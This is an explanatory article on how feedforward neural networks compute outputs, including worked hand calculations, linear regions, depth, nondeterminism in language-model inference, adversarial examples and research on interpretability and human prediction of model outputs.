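# Why a neural network's output can be calculated by hand but is hard to foresee: computation and interpretability

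## How does a feedforward network turn an input into an output, and can a person do it by hand?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. Neural networks recognise speech, sort images, translate texts and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a feedforward network, the basic kind, numbers move only from the input towards the output. Every step is a multiplication, an addition or a short fixed rule, so anyone who has the network's internal numbers can repeat the calculation and check it.

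A pupil who can multiply negative numbers can calculate a small network's output by hand. Yet even the engineers who built a large network usually cannot tell from its internal numbers how it will respond to a new input, or why it responded to an earlier one as it did. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such explanations.

### Nodes, layers and the forward pass

A network consists of nodes, which many textbooks call neurons or units. All of them do the same small job. Boston University's *NN II*, a lecture on building a network from scratch, gives the steps: the node collects its inputs, multiplies each one by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one more number, the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b, the sum is

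z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

which mathematicians shorten to z = w·x + b. The activation function then turns z into the number that the node puts out, its activation a. A common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one by zero:

a = ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For example, a node might have the weights 2 and −1 and the bias −3. For the inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the node outputs 4. For the inputs 1 and 1, the sum is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, and the node outputs 0. The weights and the bias are the node's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activation changes with the input. A file of a network's weights therefore contains no activations, because these are computed only when somebody supplies an input.

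ReLU is also easy to calculate on paper, because a person only has to check the sign of the sum. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, or the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. These need a calculator or a table of exponentials. Kovashka (2021), in *Neural Net Examples*, gives students a sigmoid exercise in which every weight is 0.1. The hidden node receives a sum of 0.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5498. The output node then receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5498, roughly 0.155, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5387. The arithmetic is more tedious than with ReLU, but it is the same kind of calculation.

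Nodes that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), with one function per layer. The number of functions is the network's depth, which is where the "deep" in "deep learning" comes from. The last layer is the output layer, and the ones before it are called hidden only because they are neither the input nor the output. Anyone with the weights can still calculate their activations.

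Writing out every sum gets long quickly, so people put the weights of a layer into a grid of numbers, a matrix W, with one row for each node, and the biases into a list b. A full layer then takes one line, h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU applies to each entry separately. For a network with two hidden layers the complete calculation is

g = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h = ReLU(W₂g + b₂)

y = W₃h + b₃

The output layer often has no activation function, so y can also be negative. Working through these lines in order, from the input x to the output y, is called the forward pass. The Boston University lecture illustrates the layout with a network that has three inputs, hidden layers of four, two and three nodes, and two outputs. This network has 12 + 8 + 6 + 6 = 32 weights, one for each connection, and 11 biases, one for each hidden and output node, for a total of 43 parameters. One forward pass takes 32 multiplications.

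*Activity 15* (2026), a worksheet for a computing course, has students do a smaller forward pass with pen and paper. The network is supposed to judge whether a picture contains a cat, from two facts about the picture: whether there is a box in it and whether there are whiskers in it. Both inputs are 1 in the exercise. The hidden layer has three nodes, and the worksheet leaves out the biases for simplicity. The three sums are

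0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8

−0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4

ReLU leaves 0.8 and 1.4 unchanged and turns −0.2 into 0. The output node has the weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the output is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.94. The middle node's outgoing weight, 0.2, does not affect this answer because ReLU set the activation it multiplies to 0, but it might matter for a different picture. Students then repeat the calculation with NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on grids of numbers, and with PyTorch, a library that professionals use to build networks, and compare the results with the 0.94 on their sheet. PyTorch does the same multiplications and additions in a more convenient form.

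### A network for "exactly one of the two"

We learn little about a network from one input, so it helps to have an example small enough to calculate for every input of interest. The usual example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No single weighted sum can compute XOR, as Kang notes in *L2 deep feedforward networks*. Suppose that y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b gave the right answers. Its values for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But XOR requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no choice of weights and bias works. Ma (2025) explains this geometrically in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*. If the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two with the answer 1 are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them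 from the other two.

One hidden layer with two ReLU nodes is enough to solve the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

In the vocabulary above, all four weights of the hidden layer are 1, the biases of the two hidden nodes are 0 and −1, and the output node has the weights 1 and −2 and the bias 0. That makes nine parameters. The forward passes for all four inputs are:

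| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2·h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The last column is XOR. Since there are only four possible inputs of 0s and 1s, the table is a complete proof and leaves no case to trust. It is also possible to put the procedure into words. The node h₁ counts how many of the inputs are 1, the node h₂ is above zero only if both are, and subtracting h₂ twice cancels the count of two. (Other networks give the same four answers by another route, among them the sigmoid network that Pollithy, in *Calculating a feed forward net by hand*, works through.)

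The activation function, ReLU, changes only one number in this table. For the input (0, 0), it turns the sum −1 at the node h₂ into 0. The other sums are zero or positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Without ReLU, the network computes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to the single weighted sum 2 − x₁ − x₂ and gives 2 instead of 0 for (0, 0). In a network of any depth, layers of weighted sums with no activation function between them reduce to one weighted sum, so extra layers would add arithmetic without letting the network compute anything new.

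Somebody picked the nine parameters above to make the example come out neatly. *Activity 15* also sets the cat network's weights by hand, in a few lines of ready-made code, but notes that people almost never do this in practice. Instead, a programmer chooses the number of layers and nodes, the software fills in random weights, and training adjusts them. The training program compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for many examples and combines the errors into one number, the loss. For each parameter, it calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The Boston University lecture demonstrates the idea with the expression (4 × (−3) + 8) × 2 = −8. Raising the 8 to 9 changes the result to −6, so the slope for that number is 2. To lower the result, the rule subtracts the slope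 times a small factor, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 8 becomes 7.8 and the result becomes −8.4. Training repeats this process many times for all the network's parameters, so nobody writes the weights or records a reason for any of them. This procedure was far from obvious. One hidden layer is enough for XOR, but that did not help much in 1969 because researchers had no broadly effective way to train a network with hidden layers, as *Chapter 11* of an online course on the history of the field points out.

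### How long the arithmetic takes

The XOR network needs six multiplications per input. If a person does one multiplication every ten seconds, which is fast for numbers with several decimal places, and we ignore the time spent on additions, the forward pass takes one minute for XOR and a minute and a half for the cat.

A popular first project for students is a network that reads handwritten digits. The input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. Two hidden layers of 16 nodes each follow, and then ten output nodes, one for each digit. The node with the highest output gives the answer. The network needs 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 multiplications. At ten seconds each, they would take a person 36 hours, or four and a half working days. Skipping the pixels of value zero, which usually make up much of the background, would shorten the work. One person could do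 the calculation by hand, and a school class could share it and finish in an afternoon.

A language model receives a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which add two kinds of step, attention and normalisation, to the layers described so far. Attention lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it. The model multiplies a list of numbers belonging to the current token, entry by entry, with a list belonging to each earlier token, and adds up the products to get one score per earlier token. It converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses the weights to add up further lists of numbers from the earlier tokens. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers so that its entries have a standard size, which takes squaring, a square root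 and a division. A patient person could do all of this on paper, since it is arithmetic with an occasional exponential function.

Ishan Anand, a software developer, put GPT-2 into an Excel file. He used the smallest version of the language model, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 124 million parameters. The file takes up 1.25 gigabytes and anyone can download it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet*. It accepts at most ten tokens of input, as Office Watch reports, and runs poorly on Macs and in online spreadsheet programs, but it does predict the next token using spreadsheet cells. Anand explains in The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet* that a language model suits Excel because it consists mainly of mathematical operations. He had particular trouble with converting words into numbers,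 a step that comes before the model itself.

A user can click on a spreadsheet cell and see which formula produced its number, so Anand's claim in the Tom's Hardware article, "If you can understand a spreadsheet, then you can understand AI," seems right about the arithmetic. But seeing the formulas doesn't necessarily let the user explain why the numbers lead to one word rather than another. Recalculating a single token by hand would also take about 39 years at ten seconds per multiplication.

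GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a better yardstick because it is recent and its weights are public. Mistral opened a preview of the model in early October 2026 and describes it as having one trillion parameters. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 1.05 trillion, from the technical documentation. Each calculation uses only some of these parameters because the model is a "mixture of experts". Parts of it come in many parallel versions, called experts, and a small scoring step selects which of them to use for each token. At each step the model uses four of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

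The time needed to calculate a token by hand depends on the number of active parameters. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives this number as 49 billion per token, or 52 billion with the embeddings and the output layer. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also gives 49 billion and attributes the figure to Mistral. Each active weight is used in about one multiplication per token. At ten seconds each, 49 billion multiplications would take 490 billion seconds, or about 15,500 years, and 52 billion would take about 16,500 years. The actual time should fall between the two, because the output layer's weights require multiplication, while the embeddings are a table where one only looks up the numbers that represent a token. If the model used all of its parameters for every token, the work would take more than 330,000 years.

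Even this count leaves out part of attention. When the model compares the current token with the earlier ones, it multiplies activations by activations, so a count of weights doesn't include these multiplications. Their number grows with the length of the text, and Mistral Large 4 can take in up to a million tokens at once. After each forward pass, the program appends the new token to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text, so a reply of 200 tokens would take our calculator about three million years. According to KIberblick, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis measured the model on the company's servers at 161 tokens per second, which amounts to nearly eight trillion multiplications per second.

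Doing the calculation by hand would take 15,500 years, but no part of it is mysterious. Each of the 49 billion steps is as easy as the steps in the XOR table, and a computer program can carry them out and print every intermediate number, so a sceptic can check any of them.

### When the calculation does not reproduce the real output

Even a person with unlimited patience could not always reproduce a chatbot's words by hand. The most basic obstacle is that the weights may be unavailable. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 29 October 2026, and anyone may download them. Many other companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet, and the strongest models tend to come from these companies. In the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis that KIberblick reproduces, the closed models Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude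 Opus 5.5 lead with 59 and 58 points, while the best open models reach 32 and Mistral Large 4 reaches 26. Only the companies that own the closed models, and anyone they give access to the weights, can check a forward pass.

Versions of a model with the same name can also have different weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Large 4 had three more weeks of training between its preview and the release of its weights. Mistral says this raised the model's score on one programming test from 28 to 41 percent. Somebody who had saved an answer from the preview could therefore not expect to reproduce it with the published weights. For newer Nvidia chips, Mistral also offers a compressed version that stores the weights with fewer digits, and calculating with these shortened numbers can give a slightly different result.

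A language model's forward pass ends in a score for each possible next token. A chatbot usually draws the next token at random, using probabilities calculated from these scores, which engineers call sampling. To get the probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If three candidate tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program can first divide the scores by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0 and the probabilities about 87, 12 and 2 percent, so a lower temperature favours the leading token more strongly. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

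Sampling is the main reason people get different answers when they put the same question to ChatGPT several times, according to a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The network is still calculable, because the probabilities follow from the weights and the input by arithmetic, and the program draws a token at random only afterwards. A person working by hand would obtain 67, 24 and 9 percent, but would need to know the program's random number to tell which token appeared. Programs usually generate such numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, so someone who knows both can repeat the draw as well.

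Even at temperature 0, where no draw takes place, the answers often differ, for reasons to do with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. We can reproduce this on paper by keeping only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Activity 15* allows for such effects by having students check their program with a test that accepts any result close enough to the 0.94 they calculated by hand. XOR doesn't have this problem because all of its numbers are small whole numbers.

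The order of the additions varies with the load on the server, according to the Thinking Machines article quoted in Willison (2025). To save time, a server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the number of people using the service. The software may split up long sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, which changes the rounding. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common guess was that the order depended on which of a graphics chip's parallel calculations finished first, but the article argues that the typical forward pass of a language model contains no additions whose order depends on such a race. It adds that server load can affect results on other kinds of processor too.

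A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing that a reader could notice. But when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks first. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so everything after it may differ too. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. By the same account, all the runs matched when the software added in the same order regardless of batch size, though this took about 34 percent more computing. Morph sells a code-editing model and advertises its repeatable results, so its numbers deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, the variation comes from how companies choose to run their servers, and someone who knew a server's rounding rule and order of addition could follow both on paper and get the same scores to the last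 digit.

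## Why do simple steps add up to behaviour that is hard to foresee?

As the XOR example showed, layers with no activation function between them reduce to one weighted sum, so a network made only of such layers would be easy to foresee. Two of them compute

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and multiplying out gives

y = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Both brackets contain only parameters, so a person can work them out once, before any input arrives. The network that reads handwritten digits would shrink from 12,960 weights to 7,840, one for each pair of a pixel and a digit. Each weight would determine how much a given brightness at that pixel adds to that digit's score, and the amount would be the same in every image. To find the effect of a bright pixel in the top left corner, a person would need to look up only ten numbers.

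ReLU prevents this, but only in part. For any one input, each hidden node is either on, with a positive sum, or off, with an activation of zero. ReLU in effect multiplies the sum by 1 if the node is on and by 0 if it is off, so we can write it as a grid D that has ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As long as D stays the same, the layers collapse into a single linear formula, as before. But D depends on x, so a different input can switch on different nodes, and then a different formula applies.

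Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an invented network that judges loan applications. It has two nodes and takes the applicant's age and yearly income in thousands of dollars:

score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

An applicant aged 20 who earns 30 thousand dollars produces the sums −1 and 4, so her approval score is 0 and her premium is 4. She expects her income to rise steadily to 50 thousand by the age of 30, when the sums will be 2 and −2, giving a score of 2 and no premium. The first node switches on when she is 23⅓ and the second switches off when she is 26⅔, so three formulas cover the ten years. In the middle period, an extra thousand dollars adds 1 to her score and takes 1.3 off her premium. In the last period, it still adds 1 to her score but doesn't change her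 premium. Even in a network with two nodes, the effect of income varies with which nodes are on.

The inputs that share a pattern of on and off nodes form a linear region. A network with N hidden nodes has at most 2ᴺ patterns, because each node has two states. The XOR network has two hidden nodes, so it could have four patterns, but only three occur because x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1 without also exceeding 0. The digit network has 32 hidden nodes, so its limit is about 4.3 billion patterns.

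### A network that folds a line

A network with a single input shows most clearly how regions can multiply. Consider the function

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

which needs two hidden nodes. It is the XOR network with the same number x in both inputs. Between 0 and 1/2 only the first node is on, and g(x) = 2x. Between 1/2 and 1 both are on, and the formula becomes 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down to 0, like a tent. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this function to prove how much a network can gain from depth, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses the tent for the same purpose.

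Since g maps numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers in the same range, we can feed its output into another copy of itself. The factors 2 and −4 become weights of the next layer, so k copies make a network of k hidden layers with two nodes each. As x moves from 0 to 1, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The second copy's output therefore forms two tents, each half as wide as the first. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so 2k nodes produce 2ᵏ straight pieces. With ten layers, 20 nodes produce 1,024 pieces. That network has 61 parameters, and one forward pass takes 40 multiplications, or less than seven minutes at ten seconds each.

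Telgarsky's proof uses the difference between adding functions and stacking them. If one function has p pieces and another has q, their sum has at most p + q pieces, but feeding one into the other can produce p × q. A single hidden layer can only add, and each of its nodes bends the graph in one place. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives 1,023 as the minimum number of nodes that a network with one hidden layer would need to draw the same zigzag.

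The following table traces two inputs that differ by 0.001 through the ten layers:

| Layer | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.796 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.736 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.944 | 0.144 |
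| 9 | 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.576 |

The difference doubles at every layer except the eighth, whose inputs, 0.4 and 0.528, lie on opposite sides of the fold at 1/2. If the network's users read any output above 1/2 as "yes", they would get "yes" for 0.3 and "no" for 0.301. The answer would flip 1,024 times between 0 and 1, because the output crosses 1/2 once on each piece. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky's follow-up paper, notes these crossings for the general case.

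Rounding errors grow in the same way. An ordinary computer stores numbers in binary and gets 0.3 wrong at about the seventeenth decimal place. In a tent network with 60 layers, the doubling makes this error as large as the output. The program returns 0, while a person using exact decimals on paper gets the correct answer, 0.8.

Someone who knows how the tent network is built can foresee its output without going through the layers. They multiply the input by 1,024 and look at the whole-number part of the result. If it is even, the output is the part after the decimal point, and if it is odd, the output is 1 minus that part. An input of 0.3 gives 307.2, so the output is 0.8, while 0.301 gives 308.224, so the output is 0.224. Telgarsky proves an equivalent formula. The output can change sharply between nearby inputs, but this short rule describes it completely. We can find the rule because somebody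 built the network from ten identical layers with round numbers in them, whereas no such pattern is visible in a file of trained weights.

The same 20 nodes can also behave very simply. If we halve the factors 2 and −4 to 1 and −2 in every layer, the first layer's output never exceeds 1/2, and all later layers pass such numbers on unchanged. The whole network then has two pieces instead of 1,024, and the inputs 0.3 and 0.301 come out as 0.3 and 0.301. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows more generally that a tent of at most half the full height never produces extra oscillations when stacked, and that below half it shrinks from layer to layer. According to the same paper, the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its nodes. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) uses the theory of dynamical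 systems to study which functions become complicated when stacked. Mathematicians in that field have long known that applying a formula such as rx(1 − x) repeatedly can lead to very different behaviour when r changes a little. Whether a network is erratic therefore depends on its exact weights, not only on its number of layers and nodes.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

The folding also works with more than one input. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, divide the nodes of each layer into groups, one group per input, and choose the weights so that each group folds its own axis several times. Whatever the later layers do to the folded space then appears in all the places that lie on top of one another, as a single cut through folded paper makes many holes. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n nodes each, where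 n is a multiple of n₀, they prove that some choice of weights gives at least

(n/n₀)^(n₀(L−1)) × R

regions. Here R is the largest number of parts into which n straight cuts can divide the input space. With two inputs and four layers of eight nodes, the first factor is 4⁶ = 4,096. Eight lines can divide a plane into 37 parts, so the network can have at least 151,552 regions. A single hidden layer with the same 32 nodes reaches 529 at most. A fifth layer of eight nodes would multiply the deep network's figure by 16.

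It follows that a network with few nodes need not behave simply. But the theorem concerns the best possible choice of weights, not how often training finds such weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change to these weights leaves the count at least as high, so such networks are not isolated cases. They also concede that the chance of finding one at random may be very small.

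Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, argue that typical networks have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum possible. They took a network that draws a zigzag like the one above and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to its weights and biases. Most of the pieces vanished. They then proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, whatever the depth. A node creates a new boundary wherever its sum crosses zero. To create many boundaries along the line, the sum must cross zero many times, which takes very large or very well coordinated weights. With ordinary random weights, each node contributes a few crossings. As a rule of thumb, 20 nodes give about 20 pieces rather than 1,024.

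The proof does not fully rule out that training could produce the coordination that random weights lack. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until they classified 95 to 98 percent of new digits correctly, and counted the regions exactly. Along lines through a training image, the count began close to the number of nodes, dipped early in training and rose again, staying fairly close to that number throughout. Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), reports similar results for networks that had to memorise corrupted or random data, a task for which more regions would have been useful.

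These results allow some foresight. A typical network changes its formula only occasionally between two similar inputs, so someone who has calculated one output can often extrapolate to close neighbours, which wouldn't work with the tent. But these low counts are for lines and planes within the input space. In a network with three layers of 64 nodes, Hanin and Rolnick found about 40,000 regions in a square cut from one plane, roughly the square of the 192 nodes. For the whole input space, their upper bound on the average number of regions rises to 2ᴺ when a network has no more nodes than inputs, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) also records. With 192 nodes and 784 pixels, 2ᴺ has 58 digits. The true number may be far lower, but nobody has shown that the list of formulas would be short enough to read.

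Trained networks can also surprise people who test them only at selected points. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their method calculates every point along a straight line through the input space at which a node switches on or off, so it covers every input on the line. In one head-on encounter, they varied the distance to the other aircraft. The network advised a weak left turn over a long range of distances, except for an interval within that range where it advised a strong left turn. A check at evenly spaced distances had missed this interval. They also found that the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder behind the aircraft and to its left.

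The method often took only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 nodes, because most nodes never switch along a given line. This agrees with the modest counts that Hanin and Rolnick found. The method is hard to extend from a line to the whole input space, because many questions about all inputs at once are provably hard.

### When many small terms add up

Even inside a single region, where one linear formula applies, a network's output can be hard to foresee if the formula has many terms. Suppose a node has 1,000 inputs whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1. If we raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other input by 0.01, each change adds only 0.001 to the node's sum, but together the 1,000 changes add 1. If we instead raised or lowered each input by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 0.03. A person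 who tried small random changes would conclude that the node is stable, and would almost certainly miss the combination of changes that moves the sum by 1.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers have such weak spots. They made a network mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people could hardly see. The same changes could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. An early guess was that the networks' nonlinearity created small pockets of wrong answers among the right ones, somewhat as in the tent network.

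*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong, to the way many small changes add up. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the worst direction and the weights have an average size of m, their weighted sum changes by ε × m × n. The same small change to each pixel therefore has a larger total effect in an image with more pixels. The paper's method for making adversarial examples calculates slopes as in training, but for the inputs rather than the weights. It works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises it.

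A step of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave a photograph. That is about the smallest difference in brightness that a common image file can store. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a larger step of 0.25 on MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. The error rate of a purely linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. When the researchers added such images to the training of a similar network, its error rate on them fell to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86 and 91 percent, which fits the arithmetic above, because random changes almost never line up with the weights.

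*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that adding one fixed, nearly invisible pattern to natural photographs could change a classifier's label for most of them, and that the pattern also worked on other networks.

Researchers still dispute how much of this the small terms explain. The arithmetic is exact for a single node, and the model for 3s and 7s only adds, but deep networks are a harder case. The explanation assumes that networks are close to linear near ordinary images. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption with their line method and rejected it for several networks. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that further support the linear explanation, but also notes the objection that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. It also describes a rival account, in which networks rely on patterns that help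 to tell the categories apart but that people fail to notice. As evidence for this account, researchers have trained a working classifier only on adversarial examples. If this account is right, a person who looks at the picture cannot foresee the label because the network uses information that the person misses.

Zhao's July 2026 monograph has a chapter on attacks, defences with a mathematical guarantee, and the limits that high-dimensional inputs impose. Zhao cautions that a guarantee may hold only for a specified kind of attack, which may not resemble the way inputs change in ordinary use.

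### What a person can keep in mind

People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, which is why most of us need paper to multiply two three-digit numbers. The ten-layer tent network stays within this limit because a person calculating its output has to remember only one number between layers. The XOR network requires two. The digit network passes on 16 numbers at a time. Those from the first layer are each calculated from 784 pixels, and their effect on the output depends on which of the 32 hidden nodes are on. A person can write the numbers down instead of remembering them, but still attends to one multiplication at a time, and could finish all 12,960 without noticing anything that helps predict the output for the next image.

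To foresee the output, a person needs something shorter than the calculation, like the even-or-odd rule for the tent. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that every network has such a shortcut, and they compare two games to explain why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has vastly more possible games, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well, though people have long tried to do so in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects or use language to be more like Go, because such networks store facts about a complicated world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts can't be derived from a general principle, so a short description would have to leave most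 of them out.

As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of the compressed versions either. The figure reflects the methods of 2019, and the failure of one kind of compression does not rule out other descriptions. They accept that somebody may find a suitable language for describing trained networks. A single node often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious first step of naming what each node responds to.

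Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They write about how networks learn, where researchers can likewise record every weight and activation. They say the difficulty is "not opacity, but complexity", because very many parts affect one another in nonlinear ways. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases and solved it by describing temperature and pressure instead of every molecule. Simon and colleagues expect comparable laws for neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against this comparison for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique, and the same worry seems to apply to the nodes of a trained network. The two positions are compatible to some extent, since Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict averages and other summary figures. Such a law could predict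 how many of a thousand new photographs a network will get wrong without predicting which ones.

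## How well do people predict what a network will output?

Users usually care more about what a model will do with one particular input than about such averages. Researchers can test how well people predict this by letting them get to know a model and then asking them to guess its next output.

People can try to predict a network's output from their experience with it or from its weights. Someone who has used a chatbot for months can often tell how it will answer a familiar sort of question, even without knowing how it works. An unfamiliar question is harder, because it may differ from earlier ones in a way that changes the answer. Predicting from the weights means examining the parameters and working out the effect of a new input without running the whole forward pass.

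### Early experiments with small models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it helps people to see a model's formula, using a model much simpler than a neural network. The model estimated the prices of New York flats with a single weighted sum. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight facts about each flat, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, 998 online participants each worked with one version, with its weights either shown or hidden. They studied ten flats with the model's estimates and the real prices, then guessed the model's estimates for twelve more.

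Participants who saw the two-part formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-part formula guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. A repeat with new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result. Anyone with a pocket calculator could have worked out the eight-part estimate, but so many numbers apparently overwhelmed people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that the two-part formula would help, but they noticed only afterwards that people did poorly with the eight-part one, so that finding is a little less certain.

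One of the last flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, which made its price far too high. Participants who couldn't see the formula predicted too low a figure for the model, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account, as a person would. They had seen ten ordinary flats, where nothing suggested otherwise. But when participants then gave their own opinion of the price, those who had seen the formula corrected the model's mistake less than the others did. In a later experiment with 800 people, this difference disappeared when a message on the screen pointed out the unusual layout.

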